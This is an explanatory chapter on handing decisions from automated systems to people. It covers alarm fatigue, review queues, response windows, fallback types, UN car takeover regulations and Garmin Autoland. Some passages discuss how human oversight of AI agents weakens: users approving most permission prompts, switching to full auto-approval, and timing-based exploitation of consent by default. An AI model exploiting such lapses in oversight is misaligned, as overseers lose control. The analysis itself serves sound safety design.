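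*Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015) used video of nurses at a children's hospital. The nurses responded more slowly when the previous two hours had brought more alarms that needed no action. This is better evidence that nurses miss real alarms than the existence of false alarms alone, but the study was observational, so a nurse's workload could explain some of the delay.

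People who supervise AI agents face the same problem. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and that people stop paying close attention as the prompts accumulate. The 93% alone is weak evidence of inattention, because most of the proposed actions may deserve approval. Anthropic's coding study is stronger evidence, because the hired testers let most of the dangerous commands through.

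If users had to approve every action an agent takes, more skilled users would get more approval requests per instruction. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions and finds that one instruction sets off around five actions for a novice and 12 for an expert. A typical session has about four instructions and averages ten actions for each, so the user would have to answer some 40 requests.

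Many experienced users stop approving actions one by one. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes another Anthropic study from 2026, in which new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, a share that rises to over 40% with experience. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

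These users may have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as reproduced by The Greek Courier, notes that settings may also explain part of the shift, since Claude Code required manual approval by default and people had to learn how to change it. Neither explanation establishes that oversight improved. Users interrupt only if they notice a problem, and people are poor at watching for rare failures.

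### Ranking, batching and spare capacity

*Ranking by harm* puts the most urgent requests at the front of the queue. Suppose 18 of the 180 requests an hour are urgent, and the six reviewers always take those first. The urgent requests then wait about 35 seconds on average, even while the overall queue grows. That leaves capacity for only 102 of the other 162 requests an hour, so the entire backlog consists of non-urgent requests.

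Ranking requests needs information that the system may not have. A stopped car might not detect an ambulance behind it. In San Francisco, the dispatchers had this information, but they were on hold. Requests can also depend on one another, which a ranking that scores each car separately would miss. Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants may have had to free particular cars first.

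*Batching* lets a person answer many related requests at once. If 120 of the 180 requests come from one event and a single answer fits them all, the team is almost back to its ordinary load. When 40 invoices from one supplier show the same new bank account, one phone call can settle them. But a mistake also applies to the whole batch. For example, "treat dark signals as four-way stops" would be wrong at a junction where a police officer is directing traffic.

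Another form of batching holds routine requests until a set time each day. It spares people constant interruptions, but a reviewer facing a long list may approve all of it.

*Spare capacity* is the most dependable remedy and the most expensive. A permanent team of 13 could absorb the surge, but each person would be busy only 23% of the time on an ordinary day. A reserve of people who normally do other work costs less, provided they can arrive quickly. If seven people join the six after 20 minutes, when the backlog has reached 20 requests, the larger team clears it in another 15 minutes. The reserve needs regular practice and should work in a place unlikely to be disabled by the same event. Waymo began recalling cars to its depot at about 3 pm on the day of the San Francisco outage because its own facilities had lost power.

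### The danger in a review budget

A *review budget* is a limit on how many requests a team should receive, and the designer sets the thresholds to stay within it. Dai and colleagues similarly want designers to weigh missed detections, false alarms and delays against the reviewers' workload when setting thresholds. Setting a budget is good design practice because the cost threshold for uncertainty assumes that a reviewer is available, while a budget forces the designer to drop the triggers that catch the least.

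Letting the system raise its thresholds automatically whenever staff are busy is dangerous. In the earlier table of 1,000 cases, the least certain 200 contained 32 errors (16%), and the other 800 contained eight. Suppose the company gets 1,000 such invoices a day and its team can review 250, enough to cover the doubtful 200. Then several banks merge and change their account numbers, and one day 600 invoices are doubtful.

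If the threshold rises to fit the budget, the agent decides 350 doubtful invoices by itself. If they are as risky as before, it gets 56 of them wrong, at a cost of €280,000. If the threshold stays the same, the 350 invoices wait for review. Late fees of €30 each come to €10,500, review costs €7,000, and the mistakes of a reviewer who errs 1% of the time cost about €17,500. The total is about €35,000, and the team clears the backlog in seven working days if demand returns to normal.

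The company would do better to limit how many cases each reviewer takes in a day, and to keep fixed gates out of the budget, than to raise the threshold. The one good argument for raising it is that overloaded reviewers make more mistakes, which raises the cost threshold itself, to 5.4% in the earlier example. But the doubtful invoices, at 16%, are still far above that.

An invoice can wait with little harm, but waiting may be dangerous for a car in the middle of a junction, depending on how safely the system can stop. For such systems, it is better to take on less work when the team is busy. Waymo did this when it suspended rides, but only after almost an hour of unusually heavy demand. A company could instead set the limit in advance, based on how long requests are waiting. With six reviewers and three minutes per request, 15% of requests wait more than a minute at 80 requests an hour,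 and 42% do at 100. A limit set at the team's full capacity of 120 would therefore take effect too late.

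## What should a system do when nobody answers?

A request can go unanswered even when a team has enough people. The reviewer may be asleep, the message may go to someone who has left the company, or the fault that triggered the request may also have cut the connection. The designer therefore has to decide in advance how long the system will wait and what it will do if nobody answers.

### How long can a system wait?

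The response window can be no longer than the time until harm, less the time the system needs to detect the problem and complete its fallback:

response window ≤ time until harm − detection time − fallback time

Suppose a cooling fault will make a chemical vessel burst in 12 minutes. The sensors take one minute to detect the fault, and an automatic shutdown takes three minutes to make the vessel safe. The operator has at most eight minutes to respond, because a shutdown that starts any later will finish after the vessel bursts.

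Even a response within the window can come too late. If the operator decides after seven minutes to open a relief valve by hand, and that takes five minutes, the vessel bursts a minute before the valve is open. Acknowledging the alarm should therefore not cancel the shutdown. When the eight minutes are up, the system should go ahead with the shutdown unless the pressure is already falling.

Chemical engineers do a similar calculation for "process safety time". Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, estimate it as

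process safety time = (value at which harm occurs − alarm setting) / rate of change

Akintoye and Harrow applied this to part of a plant that makes para-xylene, an industrial chemical. Gas normally left one compressor at 62°C, the alarm was set at 80°C and the design limit was 120°C. If the temperature rose by 4°C a minute, the alarm would sound 10 minutes before the gas reached the limit. Real faults rarely develop at a constant rate, so they checked their estimates with a simulation of the plant.

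An industry guideline cited in the study recommends allowing operators at least 20 to 30 minutes to respond to a safety alarm. All three simulated faults left far less time, so the study concluded that an alarm could not count as effective protection against any of them. An earlier alarm doesn't always solve this. If the temperature rose by 4°C a minute, even an alarm set at the normal temperature of 62°C would leave only 14.5 minutes, and it would sound constantly.

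In any hand-off, if people need longer to respond than the window allows, the hand-off cannot be the safety measure. The system must be able to complete its fallback without help, or it should not operate at that tier. It can still send the request, since someone who responds quickly may find a better option than shutting down. As with drivers, designers should allow for slow responders, not just average ones. *Operator Response Time*, a definition from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, can mislead because it uses that phrase for the time available before someone must act, not the time people take.

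People also fail to respond correctly when they have enough time. Guidance from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives a typical failure rate of one in 10 for an operator's action, and one in 100 at best. Suppose operators at a plant receive 20 urgent requests a year and fail to deal with two of them. The plant would have two accidents a year without a fallback, but one every 50 years on average with a fallback that fails once in 100 times.

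That calculation assumes the two failures are independent and that the fallback works as well as its designers believe. At the Buncefield oil depot in England, as Akintoye and Harrow describe, a faulty sensor kept an alarm about a rising fuel level from reaching the operator. A separate safety switch should have stopped the flow, but it failed too, and the tank overflowed and exploded. Because a fallback rarely runs, a fault in it can go unnoticed until the fallback is needed. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* calls for more training, testing and maintenance for alarms that protect against major accidents than for ordinary alarms. It treats the sensor, the alarm, the operator and the equipment the operator uses as one safety function, so testing only the alarm is not enough.

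### Seven kinds of fallback

| Fallback | What the system does | Where it suits | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Drops the action and reports this | A payment to an unknown account | A necessary action never happens |
| Hold | Keeps the action ready without carrying it out | An invoice due next week | A deadline passes or the facts change |
| Undo | Reverses the steps it has taken | Changes to a database | Other people have already acted on them |
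| Revert to a simpler mode | Switches to a method with fewer inputs | Insulin dosing without a glucose reading | The simpler method misses a change |
| Continue in a reduced way | Does the same job more slowly or in fewer cases | A car engine with a minor fault | The fault gets worse |
| Move to a safe state | Brings the process to a point where it can wait | A delivery robot in a corridor | Getting there creates a new danger |
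| Call another person | Sends the request to a deputy | A hospital with several doctors on duty | The deputy is unavailable for the same reason |

Rolling back can undo a mistake only if the action is reversible. *Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes rollback for laboratories in which an AI plans experiments and robots carry them out. Before each physical step, the software reserves the equipment, simulates the step and tests it against safety limits. If any stage fails, the software aborts the step, rolls back and logs what happened. But software can't separate two chemicals once the robot has mixed them. The system therefore has to ask a person before that step, and any fallback after it needs another method, such as cooling the mixture.

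Refusing partway through a task can also do harm. If a travel booking program cancels a flight and then asks for approval to book a more expensive one, a refusal leaves the traveller with no flight. The program should ask for approval of the whole exchange before it cancels anything.

If two operators each independently miss one request in 10, both will miss only one in 100. But waiting for one operator before calling another uses up the response window. If the operators at the chemical plant share eight minutes and each needs five, calling them one after the other leaves at least one with too little time. Calling both at once gives each the full eight minutes, but each may assume the other is responding, so the request should name who is in charge if both answer.

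### Fail-safe and fail-operational design

After a fault, a fail-safe system stops its normal work and moves to a safe state, while a fail-operational system keeps a necessary function going. Engineers agree on this broad distinction but not on how much of the function has to be kept. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) found conflicting definitions in the literature and proposed a stricter set. Under these definitions, a fail-operational system still performs at its normal level or better. A system that keeps working below that level is "fail-degraded", such as a car engine that limits its speed after a fault so that the driver can finish the trip.

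*System Reliability Engineering in the Age of Industry 4.0* (2024) makes a similar distinction but allows degraded operation as part of a fail-operational design. In *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021), a fail-operational car keeps working after a failure and starts moving to a safe state. A buyer who sees "fail-operational" in a specification should therefore ask how much of the function remains after a failure, and for how long. The broader sense, which includes degraded operation, is more useful for hand-offs because some of the service often needs to continue when a request goes unanswered, but seldom all of it.

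Stolte and colleagues illustrate the difference between fail-safe, fail-operational and fail-degraded with a car steered electronically by two motors. If one motor develops a fault, it stops applying force, so the motor itself is fail-safe. If the other motor is strong enough to steer normally by itself, the steering system as a whole is fail-operational. If it is weaker but can still steer the car safely, the system is fail-degraded.

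These labels apply to particular combinations of faults. The same steering system might survive the loss of either motor but not both. A designer who calls a system fail-operational should therefore list the faults it can survive, including likely combinations of a fault and an absent person. Losing the network, for example, can trigger a request and prevent anyone from receiving it.

Fail-operational design usually costs more because it needs spare equipment. *Formal Verification* lists duplicate steering and braking, and redundant sensors and control algorithms. A driver who constantly supervises can serve as the backup, so a simpler system can switch itself off after a fault.

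The engineering association IEEE (2024) published IEEE 7009, a general standard that sets out methods and tools for developing and using fail-safe mechanisms in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. According to StandICT.eu's catalogue entry, *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, it includes procedures for rating how well a system fails safely, on a scale from weak to strong, and instructions for improving a poor result. IEEE's own summary doesn't mention the scale. A scale is sensible because a fallback that works in nine faults out of ten is better than none but shouldn't get the same rating as one that works in all ten.

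In *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, Wallace, who chairs the standard's working group, calls the standard a "requirement-based framework" and describes the list of 505 sources, mostly systematic reviews, that accompanies it. The list doesn't prove that the standard works, and Wallace warns that a listed source may not have influenced the text. A follow-on project, IEEE's *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, is more relevant to hand-offs because it covers interventions when a system already in operation behaves anomalously.

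### When an approval request expires

"When in doubt, stop" is a reasonable rule for most office work, because an unsent email or unpaid invoice can usually wait. An agent can apply it by treating silence as refusal. Under consent by default, the agent instead goes ahead unless someone objects in time.

The costs of the two possible mistakes determine which default is cheaper. Let *p* be the chance that the action is wrong, *C* the cost of a wrong action and *D* the cost of failing to take a right one. Consent by default is cheaper on average when

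*pC* < (1 − *p*)*D*

The earlier invoice is for €4,200, lists an unfamiliar bank account and has a €30 late fee. If there is a 5% chance that the account belongs to a fraudster, paying by default costs an average of €210, while holding the payment costs an average of €28.50, so the agent should hold it.

Suppose the agent asks whether to renew the company's web address, which expires at midnight. Renewal costs €15, and losing the address would cost €10,000 if the company still wants it. Even if there is only a 1% chance that it does, letting the address expire costs €100 on average, which is more than the renewal fee, so stopping is the wrong default here.

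Consent by default has a serious weakness, though, because it turns an approval request into a notification. A fraudster who knows about it can send an invoice the evening before a public holiday, when nobody is likely to answer. Consent by default is therefore suitable only for actions the company would let the agent take alone, and never for a fixed gate. The log should record "nobody answered" instead of "approved", or an auditor will think someone checked the action.

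Before acting on a late answer, the agent should check whether the facts have changed and ask again if they have. If the reviewer clicks "approve" the next morning, for example, a colleague may already have paid the invoice by hand. When no user is present, an agent can skip the action and continue with other work, as Claude Code now does, provided that work doesn't depend on the skipped action.

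### Trading, insulin and drones

Stopping is harder to define for a trading program, because its orders stay active on the exchange after the program stops. If the program loses its connection and prices move, other traders can take advantage of its outdated orders. Many exchanges therefore offer to cancel a firm's open orders automatically when its connection drops.

Cancelling orders doesn't remove the risk from trades the firm has already made. Suppose it has bought shares worth €10 million and has an open order that would protect it if the price fell. If the exchange cancels that order and the shares fall by 2%, the firm loses €200,000. Selling all the shares at once could be worse if there are few buyers. A better fallback cancels orders that would add risk and keeps those that reduce it, but the firm has to mark each order in advance because the exchange can't tell which kind it is.

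An automated insulin system adjusts a pump's dose every few minutes using readings from a glucose sensor. If the readings stop and the user doesn't respond, the system could stop the insulin, continue at the last dose or return to a preset background dose. Stopping for hours can be life-threatening for a person with type 1 diabetes, whose body makes little or no insulin. Continuing at the last dose is also dangerous if the system had just raised it for a meal. If the preset dose is one unit an hour and the raised dose is three, continuing for four hours without readings would deliver 12 units instead of four.

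The preset dose is usually the best of the three, because a clinician or the user chose it to be tolerable without constant adjustment. But if the last readings showed glucose falling quickly, even the preset dose could worsen the drop, and a short pause might be better. The fallback should take account of the last reliable readings as well as the fact that they have stopped.

A drone that loses its control link can fly home, land where it is, or hover while the pilot tries to reconnect, but it should not switch off its motors in the air. Suppose it has enough battery for 15 minutes, needs nine to fly home and should land with two in reserve. It can then hover for four minutes while it waits for the pilot. A headwind that adds two minutes to the flight home would cut that wait to two minutes, so the drone has to keep recalculating the limit.

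To fly home, a drone must also be able to determine its position. If it has lost satellite navigation as well as the control link, it may have to land immediately, even if there are people or traffic below. An operator can reduce this danger by planning routes over places where an immediate landing would be acceptable.

### A chatbot user in crisis

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they intend to kill themselves. The chatbot requests a trained counsellor, but nobody joins the conversation. A company that follows the "stop" rule might have the chatbot end the conversation to avoid saying anything harmful. That may be the worst choice, because it cuts off the only contact the user has at that moment and may feel like a rejection.

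Nobody knows how long the user has, so the response window can't be calculated here, and the fallback should begin at the same time as the request for a counsellor. The chatbot can give the details of a crisis line, encourage the user to contact someone nearby and suggest moving away from anything dangerous. It should keep trying to reach a counsellor and tell the user that none has joined yet, because a user who believes help is on its way may not call anyone else.

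The chatbot's earlier replies may have contributed to the crisis, which is a good argument against simply letting it continue. A fail-degraded design can address this by keeping the conversation open but switching to a narrower mode, with responses that clinicians have reviewed and no discussion of methods. If that mode malfunctions, showing a fixed message with crisis contacts is better than closing the chat window.

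It is harder to decide whether the system should alert the emergency services without the user's agreement. An alert could save a life, but it could also send police to someone who was describing a character in a novel. Some users may stop disclosing suicidal thoughts if they expect an alert. The company needs to settle the policy beforehand with clinical advice. It also needs to test the policy, because the case for this fallback is based on reasoning, not trial results.

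### Emergency automatic landing

If an aircraft's pilot is unconscious, the fallback must be able to land it. Garmin's Autoland can do this for small aircraft. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, a notice from the US aviation regulator, explains that a pilot or passenger can start it with a button. It can also start by itself if it senses erratic flying, or after an automatic emergency descent. In both cases it first checks whether the pilot responds. In Piper's version, according to Fliegerfaust's *Garmin Autoland system*, it can also start if the autopilot's levelling mode stays on for two minutes.

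Once active, Autoland broadcasts a Mayday call and gives air traffic controllers 25 seconds to move other aircraft. It then flies to an airport it has chosen based on factors such as weather and runway length, and lands.

The emergency descent before it is a particularly good fallback because it may help the pilot respond again, while most fallbacks only make up for the missing person. Garmin says that if the pilot doesn't respond to repeated queries, the aircraft descends and then levels off to give the pilot a chance to resume flying. A pilot who has passed out from lack of oxygen may recover in the thicker air.

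Autoland has limits that would be unacceptable on a routine flight. It can't see and avoid other aircraft, doesn't follow controllers' instructions and doesn't check whether a runway is closed. If it loses its satellite signal, it flies straight on until the signal returns. These limits are tolerable because the alternative is an aircraft that nobody is flying. They are harder to justify when the pilots are conscious, as they were the first time Autoland landed an aircraft in a real emergency.

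King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* reports that on 20 December 2025, a twin-engine King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure at about 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. Autoland engaged automatically, broadcast "pilot incapacitation" and landed the aircraft safely near Denver.

According to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, both pilots had put on oxygen masks and were never incapacitated. It said they left Autoland on because they were flying in cloud and ice over mountains and didn't know why the cabin had lost pressure, and that they were ready to take over if Autoland malfunctioned. The operator was describing its own crew, so this account is not independent. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) reports that the FAA was investigating. ABC first reported that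 a pilot was incapacitated, based on the automated broadcast, and later corrected the story.

The broadcast stated more than Autoland could establish. Autoland can detect that nobody has responded, but not whether the pilots are unconscious, busy or content to let it fly. "No response from the pilot" would have been accurate, and controllers could still have cleared the way.

The operator also described the system as all-or-nothing, and said that the pilots communicated as well as they could within its constraints. A more flexible design might let a conscious pilot choose a different airport while the automation keeps flying. But sharing the work could leave the pilot and the automation each relying on the other, so a designer would have to show clearly which of them controls what.

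The landing shows that Autoland can complete the whole sequence in a real emergency, but it is much weaker evidence of how often Autoland will succeed. With one success in one attempt, a standard 95% lower bound on the true success rate is 5%. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, reports that this was still the only recorded real-world activation ten months later. Confidence in such a rarely used fallback has to come mainly from deliberate testing.

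### A fallback ladder for robots

For robots, ARC combines several fallbacks into a fixed sequence. Eide and Holt require a robot that meets an exception to go through five steps:

1. Secure any objects it is holding.
2. Announce its status.
3. Withdraw to a safe position.
4. Notify the responsible person.
5. Wait for human intervention.

Suppose a robot in a care home is carrying hot soup when a fault makes its navigation unreliable. It puts the tray down securely, tells the people nearby that it has a problem, moves out of the corridor if it can do so safely, calls a nurse and waits. Securing the soup first makes sense because moving with a loose tray could scald someone.

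The order works less well when the exception is itself an emergency. If a resident has fallen, the robot should call the nurse at once, without waiting until it has withdrawn. It could send that message while it secures the tray, since the two tasks don't interfere. If the nurse doesn't come within a set time, the robot should call a second person, and it needs enough battery to keep calling.

ARC makes the ladder obligatory. Skipping it counts against a robot's record even if the problem resolves itself. This is a good rule, because otherwise a lucky escape would look the same as a sound response. However, meeting the 98% pass mark is weak evidence of reliability unless the robot has faced enough exceptions. A robot that follows the ladder in 49 out of 50 exceptions just passes, but its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 9%. A site can get more evidence by staging exceptions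 instead of waiting for them.

### Who may restart the system?

A system in a safe state also needs a rule for leaving it. Stolte and colleagues cite engineers who hold that a fail-safe system should stay in its safe state until someone takes a further step, such as resetting it from outside. This is the right default when nobody knows why the system entered that state, since a system that misjudged the situation may also misjudge whether it has recovered.

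An automatic restart is reasonable when the cause is clear and has gone away. Autoland, for example, can't wait for someone to reset it after it loses its satellite signal, because there may be nobody able to do so. A drone can accept its pilot's commands again when the link returns, but only after the link has stayed up for some seconds. Otherwise a weak signal could make it switch repeatedly between flying home and obeying the pilot.

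The authority and evidence needed should increase with the possible harm:

| Why the system stopped | Who may restart it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| An approval request expired | The reviewer | The facts behind the request haven't changed |
| A connection failed | The operator on duty, or the system itself if harm is unlikely | The link is stable and the records on both sides agree |
| A guardrail tripped repeatedly | Someone with no stake in finishing the task | The cause is known, and a replay of the case gives the right result |
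| Someone was hurt or nearly hurt | A named safety manager | An investigation is complete, and the system has passed a supervised trial |

Comparing records matters because a system can lose its connection halfway through an action. Suppose a trading program sends an order for 10,000 shares and the link fails before the exchange confirms it. If the program restarts and sends the order again, the firm may end up with 20,000 shares. Before resending, the program should check which orders the exchange received.

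A system can restart at a lower tier than it had before. ARC's demotion is automatic, so the person who clears the fault doesn't have to argue for a lower tier. An office agent could similarly restart with a person approving every action for the first day.

Automatic restarts also need a limit. If a program crashes every ten minutes and restarts itself each time, it can repeat the same harmful action 144 times a day while appearing to recover. After two or three restarts for the same reason, it should stay in the safe state until a person has found the cause.

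## What happens, and who is liable, when a driver does not respond?

The rules for cars cover unanswered hand-off requests in unusual detail. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) governs the approval of automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. These are SAE Level 3 features, so the driver may look away but must take over on request. The first version of the regulation capped their speed at 60 km/h, and the version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h.

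### What makes the car ask

The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". Some of its triggers concern the road or the car, and others concern the driver.

| Trigger | When the car must issue the demand |
|---|---|
| Planned event, such as a motorway exit | Early enough to stop before the exit if the driver never responds |
| Unplanned event, such as roadworks or missing lane markings | On detection |
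| Failure that stops the system meeting the regulation | Immediately on detection |
| Driver out of the seat | After more than one second |
| Driver's seat belt unbuckled | Immediately |
| Driver apparently unavailable | After a warning of at most 15 seconds |
| Driver brakes, accelerates or signals a turn | As soon as the input passes a threshold that filters out accidental touches |

The car must also hand over to the driver if its data recorder stops working. The fault doesn't affect the driving, but without the recorder it would be hard to establish later who had been in control.

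Under the rule on availability, a car could drive for 55 seconds after its driver faints before it begins to stop. The car treats a driver as available only if at least two signs, such as a blink or a deliberate head movement, have each confirmed it in the last 30 seconds. If the driver faints just after giving both signs, the car may take 30 seconds to classify the driver as unavailable, warn for 15 seconds, and then issue a demand that runs for at least 10 more. At 130 km/h, it would travel almost two kilometres in those 55 seconds. A manufacturer may design the car to react sooner, and has good reason to if the camera can detect that the driver's eyes have closed.

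### From the demand to the stop

A takeover demand begins with a visual signal plus a sound, a vibration or both. The car must immediately suspend films and other distractions on its own screens, though this rule does not cover the driver's phone. The warning must escalate within four seconds and then include vibration unless the car is stationary. Meanwhile, the system keeps driving. It may slow the car but is not normally allowed to stop it.

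The driver can take over and end the demand by steering, or by braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel. Just holding the wheel is enough only if the car confirms that the driver is attentive, for example because they are looking at the road or the mirrors. The driver can also use an off switch, which must resist accidental presses and work only when the driver has control of the steering. The rules for the switch don't require a gaze check, so a distracted driver could still take over that way.

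If the driver does none of this, the car begins the regulation's fallback, an automatic stop called a "minimum risk manoeuvre". The car must wait at least 10 seconds after the demand before starting the manoeuvre, but may start at once after a severe failure of the car or the system. In normal cases the car should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s².

| Speed | Distance covered in 10 seconds | Further distance to stop at 4 m/s² | Total |
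|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | about 200 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | about 520 m |

The regulation requires the car's sensors to have a forward range of at least 46 metres at 60 km/h and 150 metres at 130 km/h. At 130 km/h, a car reaches an obstacle 150 metres away in just over four seconds, well before the driver's 10 seconds to respond are up. The regulation therefore makes the system responsible for stopping when the lane is blocked. Braking at 5 m/s² from that speed would take about 130 metres, leaving a margin of 20 metres on a dry road. On a slippery road, the car has to lower its speed accordingly.

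So the driver is not relied on to avoid a sudden obstacle. The 10 seconds are a reasonable minimum for their intended use, when the system can still drive but soon will not be able to. Most drivers in the takeover experiments responded within 10 seconds, but the slowest took more than twice as long. The regulation sets no maximum, so a manufacturer may allow more time.

### Stopping in a live lane

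The manoeuvre must end wherever the risk is lowest in the circumstances, which may be the hard shoulder, an emergency refuge, the slowest lane or the lane the car is already in. Only systems approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, and even a car that can change lanes will stop in its own lane if it cannot safely reach anywhere better.

A stationary car on a motorway is dangerous mainly because of the traffic behind it. Suppose it stops in front of a lorry, and the lorry swerves into the next lane. The driver behind the lorry, travelling at 130 km/h, first sees the stopped car from 100 metres away. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², that driver needs about 163 metres to stop, and hits the car at roughly 100 km/h. The regulation requires hazard lights from the start of the manoeuvre, but the driver cannot see them until the lorry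 moves.

The risk that a car stopped in its lane will be hit from behind is a good reason to require a lane change at higher speeds. In a traffic jam, where the 60 km/h systems mostly operate, the cars behind are slow and close enough for their drivers to notice the stopped car. The danger grows if the jam clears while the car is still stopped.

Once the car has stopped, the system switches itself off, leaves the hazard lights on and cannot move the car again without manual input. The driver has to restart the engine before using the system again. These rules do not require the car to call for help, which is a serious omission if the driver has had a heart attack.

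### Features with and without a fallback user

On 24 June 2026 the United Nations' vehicle forum, WP.29, adopted a much broader framework that also covers driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two versions, draft UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, because countries belong to different treaties.

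Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of the draft on 30 July 2026. The draft will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, by the end of January 2027. It would then take effect at once, except in countries that had objected or chosen to wait.

Global Technical Regulation 26 does not by itself bind carmakers until a country brings it into national law. Members of its treaty, which include the United States, are expected to begin the process of adopting all or part of it. A country that finds it cannot do so notifies the forum in writing, according to *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator.

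Autocrypt's *The UN GTR for ADS*, an explanation by a vehicle-security company, describes the draft's two kinds of feature, ADSF-1 and ADSF-2. Only ADSF-1 features need a *fallback user*, a person who takes over when asked. The system must verify that this person is ready before transferring control. If the fallback user is missing or does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the draft's counterpart to SAE's "minimal risk condition".

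Regulation 157 covers one kind of feature and can give exact times, while Regulation 185 covers vehicles from cars to buses and heavy lorries. According to a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on a site that tracks vehicle rules, Japan's representative explained that Regulation 185 relies less on strict tests with pass marks. Manufacturers instead present a *safety case*, a reasoned argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must also have audited safety management systems and keep monitoring their vehicles on the road.

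This flexibility is sensible, since a bus full of standing passengers cannot safely brake as hard as a car. It also leaves drivers and courts less certain how long a takeover request must last. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA welcomed the framework as a beginning, not definitive validation of the technology.

In April 2026, SAE objected to draft guidance under which ADSF-2 features could meet a lower standard for stopping than ADSF-1 features. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises the correction, under which both kinds of feature must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules after leaving their operational design domain.

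Another SAE paper, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), points out a gap in the reporting rules. Manufacturers must report a vehicle that fails to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not one that reaches it in an unsafe place, a term the draft does not define. They also do not have to report conflicts with other traffic on the way there. A company could therefore have many cars stop in live lanes without having to report any of them, unless something else, such as a crash, required a report.

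### When does a hand-over begin and end?

Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, are already asking for changes to both texts. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises the papers they submitted for a working-group meeting in Sydney in October 2026.

One paper addresses when a hand-over starts. A car may tell its user to get ready some time before it asks them to drive, and the existing text doesn't clearly define which message starts the procedure. Suppose a car warns that the motorway is about to end, requests a takeover 50 seconds later and crashes eight seconds after that. Its manufacturer could claim that the user had 58 seconds to respond, while the user could claim eight. The paper proposes that an advance notice does not start the procedure. This rule is fairer because the notice only asks the user to prepare, and the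 rule keeps manufacturers from counting a vague early message as part of the response window.

The next difficulty is what makes a user "suitably engaged", and so fit to receive control. The current criteria include contact with the steering wheel and a gaze directed at the area relevant to driving. The five sponsors would make these changes:

- The user would have to be in a physical position to operate the controls, instead of merely touching the wheel.
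- Looking at several relevant areas would count, so a driver who checks the mirrors before moving off would not appear distracted.
- The user would also have to show an appropriate response to the transfer.

The last change comes closest to testing whether the user understands what is happening, but it needs its own definition of an appropriate response. Steering smoothly through a bend might qualify, though a driver on a straight, empty road has little to respond to.

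If the user is still not engaged when the time runs out, the sponsors want the car to abandon the hand-over, bring itself to a mitigated risk condition, and promptly tell the user that it has done so and why. If the user had asked to drive but turned out not to be ready, the car could resume driving. If there was never enough time for a transition, it should go straight to the fallback instead of starting a hand-over. These proposals are sound, but it is surprising that a text adopted in June still needs them, since Regulation 157 already links an expired demand to a stop.

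A further paper clarifies how a car should respond when a user of an ADSF-2 feature asks to take over. The existing text could be read to mean that the car must start handing over whenever someone asks, so the sponsors would allow this only if the car can assess that the person is available to drive. Otherwise a passenger who has been asleep or drinking could demand control of a car that was driving safely.

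The sponsors also want control to pass gradually. The system would reduce its own steering and braking as the driver took over, and could increase them again if the car began to respond unsafely. That could help during the half-minute or so after a takeover when drivers' steering is still unsteady. It also makes it less clear when control passes to the driver. If the car leaves the road while both the system and the driver are steering, a record that shows only "manual" or "automatic" will not be enough to determine who caused the crash.

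### When the help is remote

A driverless car with no fallback user on board may still rely on a person elsewhere. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), an April paper found 19 references to "remote" in the draft of Regulation 185, but the draft defined only remote termination.

A British paper for the October meeting, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, sorts the terms into four groups. *Remote termination* means disabling an automated feature until someone lifts the order. *Remote fleet management* means observing vehicles without driving them. *Remote assistance* means giving the car information while it keeps driving itself, and *remote driving* means that a person drives it from a distance. A delay has different effects in each group. A car waiting for advice can stay where it is, but a car whose remote driver loses the connection has no driver until its own system takes over.

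The paper suggests that regulators might write new requirements for how a vehicle should perform when expected remote support does not arrive. The queue of Waymo cars during San Francisco's power cut shows why they should. The European Commission has separately proposed requiring an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. The two proposals, both at an early stage, complement each other, because a single car needs a fallback and a company with hundreds of stopped cars needs a way to clear them.

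### Who is responsible under British law?

National law, rather than these technical rules, decides whether an unresponsive driver has committed an offence. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with the question directly. It calls the person on board a "user-in-charge", which BSI's vocabulary entry *Fallback user* (2023) equates with the fallback user on British roads.

While an authorised feature is driving, the user-in-charge is generally not criminally liable for how the car drives, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance and the car's condition. The company that obtained the authorisation must answer to the regulator for the driving, and it commits an offence if it withholds safety information or gives false information.

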